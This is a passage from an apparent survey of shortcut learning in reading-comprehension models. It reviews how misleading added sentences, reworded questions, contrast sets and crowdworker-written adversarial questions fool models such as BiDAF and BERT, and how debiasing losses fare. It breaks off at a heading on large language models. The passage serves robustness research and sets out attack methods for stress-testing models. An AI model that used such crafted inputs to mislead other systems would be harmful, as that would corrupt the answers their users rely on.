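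The errors also look like the result of a shortcut. When one of the four models studied most closely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people, the figure was 27.3%. The models also did better when the passage repeated a phrase from the question exactly. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. A model that matches words should behave this way, because the shared phrase helps the true sentence compete with the false one.

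Another procedure, AddAny, ignores grammar and searches for the ten words that lower a model's score the most. It reduced a single BiDAF model from 75.5 F1 to 4.8. Match-LSTM, a different model, scored 58.4 on the same strings of words, so much of their effect was specific to BiDAF. AddSent's sentences transferred between models much better. Those chosen to mislead BiDAF lowered Match-LSTM to 32.7, not far above the 27.3 it scored on sentences chosen to mislead Match-LSTM itself. The models therefore seem to share the weakness that AddSent exploits.

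### Training on the added sentences

Jia and Liang next generated a sentence for every training question, without the crowdworkers, and trained BiDAF on both the original and altered examples. Its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the test so that the added sentence came first instead of last and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" where AddSent always used "Jeff Dean". On this version the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a BiDAF trained on SQuAD alone. Jia and Liang suggest that the retrained model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

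The model can't have ignored the last sentence everywhere, because it still scored 75.1 on unaltered passages, compared with 75.8 before, and some of those passages have the answer in their last sentence. A slightly more complicated rule would explain both results: the model chooses the sentence that resembles the question, or the earlier one if two do. As long as the false sentence comes last, this rule finds the right sentence in both altered and unaltered passages, so the training loss does little to make the model compare the names and dates. When the false sentence comes first, the rule always picks it.

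Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both regularities. They inserted the false sentence at a random place in the passage, so choosing the earlier of two similar sentences would be right only about half the time. They also drew the fake answer at random from all SQuAD answers of the same type. Altered examples made up 20% of the training data for their model, which is related to BiDAF but stronger. The table shows F1 scores.

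| Training data | Unaltered passages | False sentence last | First | Random place | First, other fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and varied sentences | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Most of the improvement came from varying where the false sentence appeared. A model trained with the fixed list of fake answers still scored 73.65 on the last test, about three points less than one trained with random fake answers. Always putting the false sentence first in training reversed the problem. That model scored 79.81 when the false sentence came first in the test and 60.22 when it came last.

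AddSent often relies on antonyms, so Wang and Bansal also told the model which words in the question or passage had a synonym or antonym in the other. Without altered training examples, this information raised the AddSent score only from 42.45 to 44.60. With them, it raised the score from 76.95 to 78.91 and undid most of the small loss on unaltered passages. Wang and Bansal think ordinary SQuAD can't teach a model how to use antonyms because it has too few examples where a sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

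These are large gains, but every altered test in the study uses AddSent or a close variant, so the false sentences all imitate the question in a similar way, wherever they appear. A model could learn to recognize that imitation and still fail when an ordinary sentence happens to share words with the question.

### Rewording the question toward a wrong answer

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, rewrote the questions but kept the passages unchanged. One passage says that *Doctor Who* has "been televised since 1963" and that filming for HDTV started with a special in 2009. When asked "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", the model correctly answered 2009. The researchers then reworded the question using the words next to 1963 in the passage: "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?" The model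 answered 1963, although the correct answer was still 2009.

They wrote 56 such questions by hand. To see whether training could help, they had a program reword 25,000 SQuAD training questions with phrases from sentences that contained a rival answer, then retrained each model on these and the original data. The table shows F1 scores.

| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Reworded questions, after retraining |
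|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.31 | 63.18 | 73.85 |
| DrQA | 81.02 | 48.94 | 49.86 |
| BiDAF | 81.55 | 38.30 | 47.49 |

Rewording alone explains little of the drop. The three models lost only 2.0 to 3.3 points on a larger set of 1,062 questions, which a program had reworded slightly without steering them toward a wrong answer. Human annotators had checked that these questions kept their meaning. Gan and Ng report no human scores on the 56 misleading questions, so we don't know how much harder they are for people.

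After retraining, BERT recovered about 11 of the 26 points it had lost, and its score on SQuAD's development set fell only from 91.00 to 90.49. The number of questions it answered exactly had dropped from 46 of 56 to 32, and retraining raised it to 39. DrQA gained one question. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the test has so few questions. But a program wrote the training questions and people wrote the test questions, so the improvement is less likely than the one on AddSent to come from recognizing one generator's habits.

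Researchers have since used reworded questions to test language models that answer without a passage. *RoParQ* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions selected because different wordings had produced inconsistent answers.

### Small edits that change the answer

A test can add a sentence or reword a question in a way that keeps the right answer the same but is meant to make the shortcut produce a wrong one. It can also change the right answer with an edit that doesn't affect the answer the shortcut produces. A model that relies on the shortcut will then give the same answer to the original and edited versions, so it must get one of them wrong.

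In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited test examples from ten datasets to make contrast sets, which are groups of slightly different versions of one example, usually with different answers. The writers knew the datasets well, and most had helped create them.

One of the datasets was DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting and arithmetic over the facts in a passage. Some ask which of two events happened first. The passages usually describe events in the order they happened, so a model can often answer without looking at the dates. To defeat this shortcut, the researchers swapped the dates or the order of the events. Other edits changed "shortest" to "longest" or added another step of reasoning.

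MTMSN, a BERT-based model designed for DROP, scored 79.9 F1 on the original test set and 54.2 on the edited examples. It did worst on edits to the order of events, scoring 47.3, compared with 67.5 on questions with an added step. This difference is a good sign that the model relied on order, since one would expect an added step to make a question harder than a changed date would. MTMSN got every version right in 39.0% of the contrast sets, a measure Gardner and colleagues call consistency.

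On Quoref, which tests whether a model can work out whom or what an expression refers to, an XLNet model fell from 70.5 F1 to 55.4. The researchers also answered the questions themselves, and nobody answered questions they had edited. Their scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so some of the model's 15-point drop may come from harder or less clear questions. They did not run this check on DROP.

They deliberately provided no contrast sets for training, because a model could learn new simple rules from the edits. They also advise against having a model help with the edits, since the examples would reflect that model's particular faults. Most edits took one to three minutes. At that rate, 1,000 examples take 17 to 50 hours of expert work, which is practical for a test set but hard to do for a training set.

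A program can make such edits more easily if it also writes the passages. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, generated reports of invented football matches. In one, Naomi Daniel "curled in" a goal from 26 meters and Amanda Collins scored from 23 meters, so Daniel scored the farthest goal. If the report says Daniel "almost curled in" the goal, Collins scored the farthest one, but picking the name next to the largest distance still gives Daniel.

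A model trained on Wikipedia passages might fail on football reports for other reasons, so Schlegel and colleagues tested three versions of each report:

- The baseline, in which Daniel scores.
- The intervention, in which she almost scores.
- The control, which leaves out the sentence about her.

The correct answer is Collins in both the intervention and the control. If *B*, *I* and *C* are the sets of examples on which the model answers the baseline, the intervention and the control correctly, the score is

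$\text{DICE} = \dfrac{|B \cap I \cap C|}{|B \cap C|}$.

The denominator of the DICE score includes only examples where the model answers "Daniel" when she scored and "Collins" when Daniel isn't mentioned. If there are 1,000 of these, and the model also answers correctly in 300 of them when the word "almost" is added, its score is 0.3. A model that can't answer questions about football reports leaves few examples in the denominator, which makes its score unreliable.

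Schlegel and colleagues used 4,200 such groups to evaluate 12 model configurations and four training datasets. All the models performed poorly, although those based on larger language models tended to do better. A model could memorize regularities in the generated text, so for training on these reports, the researchers used one set of sentence templates for 12,000 training examples and a different set for 2,400 test examples.

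### Questions written to fool a model

AddSent and contrast sets both start from a researcher's idea of what models get wrong. In adversarial data collection, crowdworkers test their questions on a model as they write, looking for ones it gets wrong, so nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo et al., 2020) used this method to collect the three sets of questions that make up the dataset AdversarialQA, one each against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

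Questions are harder for other models when the question writers had to beat a stronger model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) trained a large RoBERTa on 23,100 examples from Natural Questions in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. It scored 76.7 F1 on SQuAD, but 50.4 on questions written to beat BiDAF, 37.0 on those written to beat BERT and 25.0 on those written to beat RoBERTa.

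Bartolo and colleagues found that training on adversarially collected questions improved scores on adversarial test sets, though Kaushik and colleagues note that the effect varied with the model used for collection and the model being trained. Higher scores on questions collected in the same way don't show that a model has become better at reading in general, or which shortcuts it no longer uses. Mikula and colleagues later examined the use of shortcuts by measuring the prediction bias of a model trained on AdversarialQA.

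Comparing an adversarial dataset with an ordinary one is also difficult, because they may differ in their writers, passages and instructions. Kaushik and colleagues solved this problem by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write questions against BERT, against ELECTRA (another pre-trained language model) or without any model. All three groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions per passage for the same basic pay. Workers writing against a model earned a bonus for each question it got wrong, and could double their pay if it got all five wrong.

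The researchers then selected the passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT. They used these passages to build three training sets, each with about 11,300 questions and the same number of questions per passage. The first contains only questions that fooled BERT. The second is a random sample of all the questions workers wrote against BERT, and the third contains questions from the group that worked without a model. The table shows some F1 scores for a large RoBERTa trained on each set.

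| Test set | Fooled BERT | Random, written against BERT | Written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, against BiDAF | 61.9 | 63.4 | 55.0 |
| Adversarial, against BERT | 42.5 | 43.6 | 32.1 |
| Adversarial, against RoBERTa | 32.2 | 31.6 | 23.4 |
| DROP | 46.8 | 51.2 | 38.9 |
| SQuAD | 77.6 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| HotpotQA | 63.3 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
| NewsQA | 50.7 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 45.9 | 52.5 | 58.3 |

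Training on adversarial questions improved scores on Bartolo and colleagues' test sets and on DROP, whose makers had also required questions that a model got wrong. Training on ordinary questions worked better on most other datasets. For BERT, it gave significantly higher scores on nine of the twelve datasets from outside the experiment.

Training on the questions that had fooled BERT usually gave worse results than training on the random selection, so discarding the failed attempts doesn't seem to help. Adding the random selection to the 23,100 original examples reduced the disadvantage further. The large RoBERTa then scored 81.8 on SQuAD, compared with 82.7 when the added questions came from the group without a model, and it still led by six to eight points on the three adversarial sets.

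The bonus changed what people asked about. In test sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the questions written without a model started with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with only 50 and 159 of the questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, so the workers learned to ask about other things. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of those written against BERT needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of those written without a model. These differences might explain why adversarial training helped on DROP, which has many numerical questions, and hurt on datasets with many questions about people and dates.

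The lower scores on ordinary datasets don't necessarily mean worse comprehension, since a model that stopped matching words and answer types could lose points on SQuAD and NewsQA while reading just as well. Checking this would require splitting the test sets into shortcut and anti-shortcut examples, but Kaushik and colleagues report only overall scores. Their experiment is strong evidence that adversarial collection brings no general improvement at this scale, but weaker evidence on whether it reduces reliance on a particular shortcut.

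### Generated questions can strengthen word matching

A model can also write additional training questions, which costs far less than paying people to write them. But a question generator learns from existing datasets, and may reproduce the patterns that made word matching work. Shinoda and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* that question generators, like question-answering models, are biased with respect to how much wording a question shares with the passage.

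Adding the output of several recent question generators to the training data of a base-size BERT often lowered its score on questions that share few words with the passage and raised it on questions that share many. The overall score could therefore rise even as the model got worse on the questions where the shortcut of matching words doesn't work.

One proposed remedy is to replace words in the data with synonyms, so that question and passage share fewer words. With only 70,000 synthetic examples, this improved BERT on low-overlap questions and left its overall score the same or slightly lower. The study leaves open whether the same holds for datasets with less overlap than SQuAD. Synonyms also remove only one kind of match. The synonym takes the original word's place in the question, and the answer type stays the same, so a model can still choose a phrase of the expected type as well as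 before.

The other remedies have much the same limitation. Each removes a regularity from the training data, but the procedure it uses leaves traces that a model can use instead. AddSent left traces in the position of the added sentence and in the fake answers, and adversarial collection changed the mix of questions. Varying the procedure helps only with the details that someone thinks to vary, as Jiang and Bansal did with the titles of their false paragraphs. A test made by the same procedure as the training data can't reveal such a trace, because a model that relies on it scores well on both.

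### Are altered passages a fair test?

Gan and Ng object that the sentences in Adversarial SQuAD are unnatural and would not occur in real passages. Some are certainly odd, such as one in which the "Alaskan Archipelago" consists almost entirely of hamsters. Ho and colleagues also class these sentences as unnatural, along with contrast sets and the football reports, but class reworded questions as natural. A model that fails on unnatural text might still do well on anything a person would ask it to read.

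How much these failures matter in practice depends on how common misleading sentences are. If 5% of real passages contained one, and a model lost 29 points on those passages, as the sixteen models did on average with AddOneSent, its overall score would fall by about 1.5 points. But a system that searches for passages before answering is likely to encounter misleading sentences more often than one that is given a single Wikipedia paragraph.

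Collecting new text without altering it is one way to avoid the objection. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller and colleagues (2020) gathered new test questions on *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. People did almost as well on these as on SQuAD's own test set, losing 0.1 F1 on the newspaper articles, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. SQuAD models were robust to some of the change, but much less so than people on two of the three sources. People also scored well above the best model on every source.

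SQuAD models therefore have trouble with natural text too, and human scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the new questions were not much harder. But shortcuts may not be the cause. Reddit posts and product reviews differ from Wikipedia in vocabulary, spelling and style, and a model could fail on them because it was trained on few questions about such text. Adversarial SQuAD is less natural, but its results are easier to interpret because the original passage remains intact and almost all the wrong answers come from one added sentence.

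## Training objectives that discount the shortcut

Altered training data can contain new regularities for a model to exploit. Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the loss, so that answering with the shortcut reduces it less. Most of these methods use a bias model to measure how well the shortcut alone answers each training question, as Ko and colleagues did with answer positions.

### Giving shortcut questions less weight

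The simplest method multiplies the loss on each question by 1 − *b*, where *b* is the probability that the bias model assigns to the right answer. If *b* is 0.9, the question counts a tenth as much as usual. Clark and colleagues used this reweighting on SQuAD as a baseline for their own methods. Their bias model for word matching compares the question with each sentence of the passage using TF-IDF, a measure of shared words in which rare words count more. The model gives every word in a sentence the same score.

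Reweighting had almost no effect. On AddSent, Jia and Liang's test with misleading sentences, a version of BiDAF scored 42.5 F1 after ordinary training and 42.7 after reweighting. This may be because the bias model gives every word in a sentence the same score. In a 25-word sentence, the right starting word can therefore get a probability of at most 1/25, or 0.04, so the question's weight can't fall below 0.96, even if the bias model always picks the right sentence.

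Clark and colleagues saw a similar failure on an inference dataset with an artificial cue that usually ruled out one of three labels. The bias model gave the right label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so almost all the weights were the same. They add that reweighting needs at least a few examples on which the shortcut fails, because otherwise the model has no better examples to learn from.

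### Ensembles against word and type matching

Bias Product and Learned-Mixin, which combine the predictions of the main model and the bias model during training, work better with such a bias model. The low probability of each word doesn't affect them, because the result depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of words in different sentences. The table shows F1 for the same version of BiDAF. The bias model here ignores pronouns and numbers when it compares sentences.

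| Training | AddSent | AddOneSent | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.5 | 53.9 | 80.6 |
| Reweighting | 41.6 | 53.1 | 80.6 |
| Bias Product | 47.2 | 57.7 | 78.6 |
| Learned-Mixin | 42.3 | 53.5 | 80.4 |
| Learned-Mixin with entropy penalty | 51.8 | 60.7 | 75.9 |

Without the penalty, Learned-Mixin gave the bias model an average weight of only 0.13, so the main model could still learn word matching. With the penalty, the main model gained about nine points on AddSent but lost almost five on ordinary questions.

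The nine-point gain is probably optimistic. Clark and colleagues excluded pronouns and numbers from the comparison because the misleading sentences never repeat these from the question, so the bias model uses knowledge about the test. When it compared all the words, the gain shrank to less than six points, and the loss on ordinary questions grew to more than six. Clark and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty on the test set itself, since they had no other data with a similar change. Bias Product, which has no such setting, gained 4.6 points with the filtered comparison and 1.9 without the filter.

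Wang and Bansal gained about 34 points on AddSent by training on altered passages. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that such training solves the test easily, but their own model never saw a misleading sentence in training, so it can't have learned to recognize the patterns in program-written ones.

They tested type matching with TriviaQA by removing every question about a place from the training set and then asking only about places. A model trained this way can learn that the answer is never a place. The bias model was given only the labels a program had assigned to names in the passage, such as "person" or "location". With the penalty, Learned-Mixin raised exact match on the place questions from 41.2 to 47.8, but lowered it by 1.5 points on ordinary development questions. In the same experiment with questions about people, exact match rose from 39.7 to 44.4. They again used the test set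 to choose the penalty.

These methods usually lose some accuracy on ordinary questions. When the bias model already gives the right answer a high probability, the combined prediction is mostly correct, so the main model learns little from the question. Clark and colleagues compare this to having less training data. They write that a method would ideally make the model solve these questions without the shortcut.

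### Lowering the model's confidence

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, confirmed this explanation on an inference dataset. Their product-of-experts model lost accuracy mostly on examples that the bias model could solve. Adding the bias model back at test time restored the accuracy, but the combined model then relied on the shortcut again.

Their own method, confidence regularization, keeps the right answer of every example as something to learn, and reduces how sure the model should be of it:

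1. Train an ordinary model, called the teacher, and record the probability *p* it gives each possible answer.
2. Train a bias model, and let β be the probability it gives the right answer.
3. Flatten the teacher's probabilities according to β.
4. Train a new model of the same kind to reproduce the flattened probabilities.

The formula for the third step is

$S(p, \beta)_j = \dfrac{p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1-\beta}}$.

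Suppose the teacher model assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to three answers. If the shortcut is no help, β is 0 and these numbers stay the same. If β is 0.8, they become 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22. The right answer still has the highest probability, but training no longer rewards the model for being certain of it. If β is 1, all three become 0.33, so the model learns nothing from the example about which answer is right.

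Utama and colleagues tested BERT on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that use the same words whether or not one sentence implies the other. Their training objective raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, while accuracy on the ordinary development set stayed at 84.3%. Product of experts did equally well on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the ordinary test set.

About 3 of the 8 points gained on HANS come from distillation alone and have nothing to do with the shortcut. In distillation, the new model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, and it still reached 64.4% when those probabilities were not flattened.

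The method also works less well when a shortcut is very common. In a paraphrase-detection dataset of question pairs, almost 80% of the training examples could be solved from word overlap alone, so most of the flattened targets were nearly uniform. Accuracy on pairs that share many words but differ in meaning rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%. Product of experts and Learned-Mixin reached about 50% on those pairs, but they lost far more accuracy on true paraphrases.

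### Several shortcuts at once

Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, adapted confidence regularization to extractive question answering, using four bias models. The table shows the percentage of examples each model answers correctly.

| Dataset | Question word only | Most similar sentence only | No question | Simplified BiDAF | At least one | All four |
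|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 17.9 | 51.9 | 8.8 | 32.7 | 61.9 | 3.4 |
| HotpotQA | 26.8 | 56.5 | 18.2 | 45.1 | 74.5 | 6.9 |
| TriviaQA | 29.6 | 41.6 | 26.8 | 21.3 | 58.1 | 6.2 |
| NewsQA | 16.2 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 17.4 | 31.8 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions | 47.5 | 51.0 | 38.5 | 38.7 | 64.8 | 23.2 |

The simplified BiDAF receives the whole input. Its purpose is to pick up simple patterns that the other three miss.

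Discounting every question that at least one bias model can answer would weaken most of the training data in four of the five datasets. Wu and colleagues therefore compute a single, more cautious discount for each question *x*:

$F(x) = \min_k \left(1 - \dfrac{\mathrm{EM}(B_k)}{\mathrm{EM}(\text{teacher})}\right) \beta_k(x)$

EM is exact match on the training dataset, and $\beta_k(x)$ is the probability that bias model $B_k$ gives the right answer, or 0 if it gives another answer a higher probability. If a bias model has an EM of 30 and the teacher has an EM of 60, the fraction is 0.5. If that bias model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.8, its discount for the question is 0.4. The formula takes the smallest of the four discounts. *F* then either replaces β in the flattening formula or reduces the question's weight in the loss to 1 − *F*.

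Because of the minimum, a question keeps its full value if even one bias model gets it wrong, so only about 3% of SQuAD questions and 23% of those in Natural Questions are discounted. The model learns from the rest by ordinary distillation.

After training on Natural Questions, BERT averaged 34.0 exact match on six datasets it wasn't trained on. Flattening the targets raised this average to 36.4, and weighting the loss instead raised it to 35.7. Both methods also raised the Natural Questions score by more than a point. When the researchers applied Utama and colleagues' original method to word matching alone, the average on the other six datasets rose by only 0.3 points and the Natural Questions score fell by 5.3.

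Combining the bias models clearly avoids much of the damage, but it is less clear that discounting shortcuts produced the gains. When Wu and colleagues trained the weighted version on the correct answers instead of the teacher's probabilities, its average on the unseen datasets dropped by 1.95 points, more than the 1.72 it had gained. That version's whole improvement therefore seems to depend on distillation. They also report only overall scores on these datasets, so we can't tell whether the models improved on questions where the shortcuts fail.

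### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

All these methods require researchers to know the shortcut before they can build a bias model. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues avoid this in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) by using a bias model too small to learn much beyond the shortcut. It is a version of BERT with 4 million parameters instead of 110 million, trained on the same data as the main model. They then freeze it and train the main model with it in a product of experts.

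The effect is easiest to see with two possible answers. Let *m* be the main model's score for the right answer and *w* the small model's score. The gradient that the main model receives has size

$1 - \sigma(m + w)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1 / (1 + e^{-z})$.

Suppose the main model is undecided, so *m* is 0. The gradient is 0.05 if the small model is confidently right (*w* = 3), 0.50 if the small model is undecided too, and 0.95 if the small model is confidently wrong (*w* = −3). The main model therefore learns about twenty times as much from a question the small model gets confidently wrong as from one it gets confidently right.

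To find out what the small model had learned, Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 inference examples that it got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted a contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted that one sentence implied the other and the two shared many words. Researchers already knew about both shortcuts, but the small model had learned them without anyone specifying them in advance.

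The results on SQuAD are modest. The table shows F1.

| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 88.7 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| Small model alone | 41.1 | 16.0 | 18.6 |
| BERT, product of experts | 83.1 | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| BERT, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 86.5 | 56.8 | 61.0 |

Training with the product of experts alone lowered the SQuAD score by more than five points and hardly changed the scores on tests with misleading sentences. Adding back some of the ordinary loss raised those scores by two to three points and lowered the SQuAD score by only about two. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the small model also picks up useful knowledge, which the main model should not avoid. This can happen with any bias model that trains freely on whole questions, but not with one that counts answer positions.

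A larger bias model makes the problem worse. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters on the inference task, the main model correctly classified 97% of the HANS pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer, but only 3% of those in which they suggest the right one. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs was 28%, below chance. It almost never predicted that one sentence implies another.

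The bias model can be a full-size model trained briefly instead of a small one. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, also from 2020, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych used a full-size BERT trained on only 2,000 inference examples. Sanh and colleagues report similar results for the two methods. On HANS pairs where shared words mislead, accuracy was 55.2% with the briefly trained bias model and 56.4% with the small one, compared with 26.7% after ordinary training.

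This fits Lai and colleagues' finding that models improve on shortcut questions first. But Shinoda and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, BERT and RoBERTa used word overlap early in training and relied more on a word associated with the correct answer by the end. A briefly trained bias model might therefore learn the overlap shortcut and miss the one that matters most later.

Ho and colleagues found little work on unknown shortcuts in reading comprehension. They mention a 2021 method by Ghaddar and colleagues that builds a simple bias model into the main model and trains both together, which avoids a separate training stage.

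Another approach does not need a bias model. If a model still answers confidently after much of the text has been shuffled or deleted, it may be relying on something other than comprehension, so one could train it to be less confident on such inputs. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) tried this in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Generative Question Answering*. Their models became less confident when words or sentences were missing or out of order, but did no better on out-of-distribution tests and sometimes did worse, so training a model to respond differently to damaged text does not necessarily change how it handles intact text.

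### Measuring prediction bias

Most of these studies judge a remedy by its score on another test set. Mikula and colleagues measured more directly whether a model still depends on a particular feature. Their measure, prediction bias, works as follows:

1. Compute the feature for every test question, for example the number of words between the answer and the nearest question word.
2. Split the questions into two groups at a threshold, such as seven words.
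3. Draw 800 questions at random from each group and compute exact match. Repeat this 100 times.
4. For each group, take the range that contains the middle 95% of its 100 scores.
5. Subtract the top of the lower range from the bottom of the higher one. If the ranges overlap, the prediction bias is zero.
6. Try different thresholds and keep the one that gives the largest value.

Bootstrapping, which is repeated random sampling from the same data, shows how much a score could vary by chance. Suppose one group's scores range from 82 to 87 and the other's from 70 to 76. The prediction bias is the gap between the ranges, 82 − 76 = 6, although their midpoints are 11.5 points apart.

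The measure therefore tends to understate the gap. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, its accuracy on samples of 800 questions should mostly fall within 2.8 points of that figure. When both groups score near 80%, prediction bias is five to six points smaller than the actual gap, and it does not detect smaller gaps. It is also a lower bound because another threshold might separate the questions better.

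Some questions are harder for people as well as models. To estimate how much prediction bias comes from this natural difficulty, Mikula and colleagues scored the three annotators' answers to each question in the SQuAD validation set against one another and took the smallest bias they found. Only a prediction bias above this level suggests a shortcut. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because a question can be hard for a model and easy for people even without a shortcut.

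A remedy can also reduce prediction bias by making the model worse. If scores of 85 and 70 on the two groups become 75 and 70, the gap shrinks, but the model has not improved on either group. Mikula and colleagues therefore also report the score on the weaker group.

The first comparison was between pre-trained models after ordinary training on SQuAD. The base version of BERT had the most prediction bias. Models with more pre-training tended to have less, and the large version of RoBERTa had 1.2 points less on average than the base version. Models with less prediction bias mostly did better on other datasets, although T5, which writes out its answers, scored best on them without having the least prediction bias.

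### Higher scores without less reliance

This agreement broke down when Mikula and colleagues applied remedies to BERT. They targeted six features, one at a time:

- the distance between the answer and the nearest question word
- the number of words that the question and passage share
- the similarity between the question and the answer
- the length of the answer
- the number of names in the passage that fit the question word
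- the position of the answer relative to the question's subject

They trained BERT on SQuAD with Learned-Mixin, with confidence regularization and with resampling, which repeats questions from the rarer group until both groups are equally common. The table shows the change in F1 on three other datasets, averaged over the six features.

| Remedy | AdversarialQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average |
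|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.45 |
| Learned-Mixin | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 | −5.31 |
| Confidence regularization | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 | +2.33 |

Confidence regularization is the best remedy by these scores and Learned-Mixin the worst, but the ranking by prediction bias is different. Only resampling lowered the targeted bias for every feature. Learned-Mixin lowered it most on average, but often lowered the score on SQuAD too. Confidence regularization sometimes raised the targeted bias. When it targeted word distance, F1 on Natural Questions rose by 7.5 points, but the prediction bias for word distance grew by 1.1. When it targeted shared words, F1 on the three datasets rose by 1.5 points on average, but the prediction bias grew by 0.9.

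Increases of about one point may be due to chance, since the researchers trained each model only once. But the gains came without a measurable drop in reliance on the targeted feature, so something else must have produced them, and distillation is a likely candidate. Confidence regularization raised the score on Natural Questions by 3.9 to 7.5 points whichever feature it targeted, as one would expect if most of the benefit came from a part of the method that doesn't change with the feature. Utama and colleagues had found that distillation alone improves accuracy on HANS, and the weighted method of Wu and colleagues lost all of its gain on unseen datasets without distillation.

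Natural Questions also dominates the averages. Without it, the average change would be −1.05 for Learned-Mixin and +0.56 for confidence regularization, a much smaller difference than in the last column.

The bias models may also partly explain Learned-Mixin's poor result. To cover six features with one procedure, Mikula and colleagues trained each bias model on complete questions from the group that BERT found easier. Such a model can learn some comprehension along with the shortcut, and Learned-Mixin then discourages both. The bias models also assigned their answers such high probabilities, often close to 1, that the main model learned to avoid correct answers, and the researchers had to scale these probabilities down. Their appendix gives the upper limit for Learned-Mixin as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, so it isn't clear which limit they used for the published scores.

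The results also depended on the settings. The researchers tuned both remedies on word distance and used the same settings for the other five features, and both remedies had their best average scores on word distance. Clark and colleagues had used an entropy penalty of strength 2.0 for Learned-Mixin on SQuAD, but the researchers chose 0.4 based on the AdversarialQA score, so that column of the table is not an independent test of Learned-Mixin. A remedy that depends this much on its bias model and settings is hard to apply to a new shortcut, especially as both methods took several times as many training steps as ordinary fine-tuning.

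### Shortcuts shared between datasets

Mikula and colleagues infer that question-answering datasets share shortcuts. If so, a model can score higher on a new dataset by relying more on a shortcut, and a successful remedy can lower its score there. Suppose a shortcut solves 80% of the questions in a new dataset. A model that uses it scores 75 on those questions and 35 on the rest, which gives 67 overall. After a remedy, the model scores 65 on the first group and 60 on the second. It has improved by 25 points where the shortcut fails, but its overall score has dropped to 64.

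One of Wu and colleagues' bias models, which sees only the question word, answers 17.9% of the questions in SQuAD and 47.5% of those in Natural Questions. A SQuAD model that gave up type matching could therefore lose more on Natural Questions than on SQuAD.

Wu and colleagues also expected their method to help least on new datasets where the same shortcuts work, and found one such case. On RelationExtraction, one of the six unseen datasets, the bias model that uses only the most similar sentence answered 57.6% of questions correctly, compared with 15% to 26% on the other five. After training on Natural Questions with flattened targets, BERT gained 0.3 points on RelationExtraction and an average of 2.8 on the others. This is only one dataset, and BERT already scored much higher on it than on the others, so it may have had less room to improve.

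For a more direct test, Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on different datasets and measured each model's prediction bias on SQuAD's validation questions. Every bias the model learned from SQuAD also appeared after training on at least one other dataset. The model trained on TriviaQA had more prediction bias than the SQuAD model on every feature. It had never trained on SQuAD, so it can't have learned these biases from SQuAD's quirks.

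It may not have learned all of them from shortcuts in TriviaQA either. SQuAD is unfamiliar to a model trained on trivia questions and long documents, and the model may lose the most points on questions that are already harder. That would widen the gap between the two groups even if the model used no shortcut. The annotators' scores can't rule this out, because they show only which questions are hard for people.

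AdversarialQA, whose questions crowdworkers wrote to fool a model, was the exception. The model trained on it had less prediction bias than the SQuAD model on every feature where the SQuAD model exceeded the human level. This may be one reason training on adversarial questions lowered scores on many ordinary datasets in the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues.

The result for AdversarialQA is less certain than the one for TriviaQA because of how Mikula and colleagues chose the thresholds. They picked the ones that gave the largest prediction bias for a BERT model trained on SQuAD, then used the same splits for every other model. The TriviaQA model had a large gap even at these thresholds, and thresholds chosen for it could only have widened the gap. The AdversarialQA model might also have a larger gap at a threshold they did not test.

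## Shortcuts in large language models

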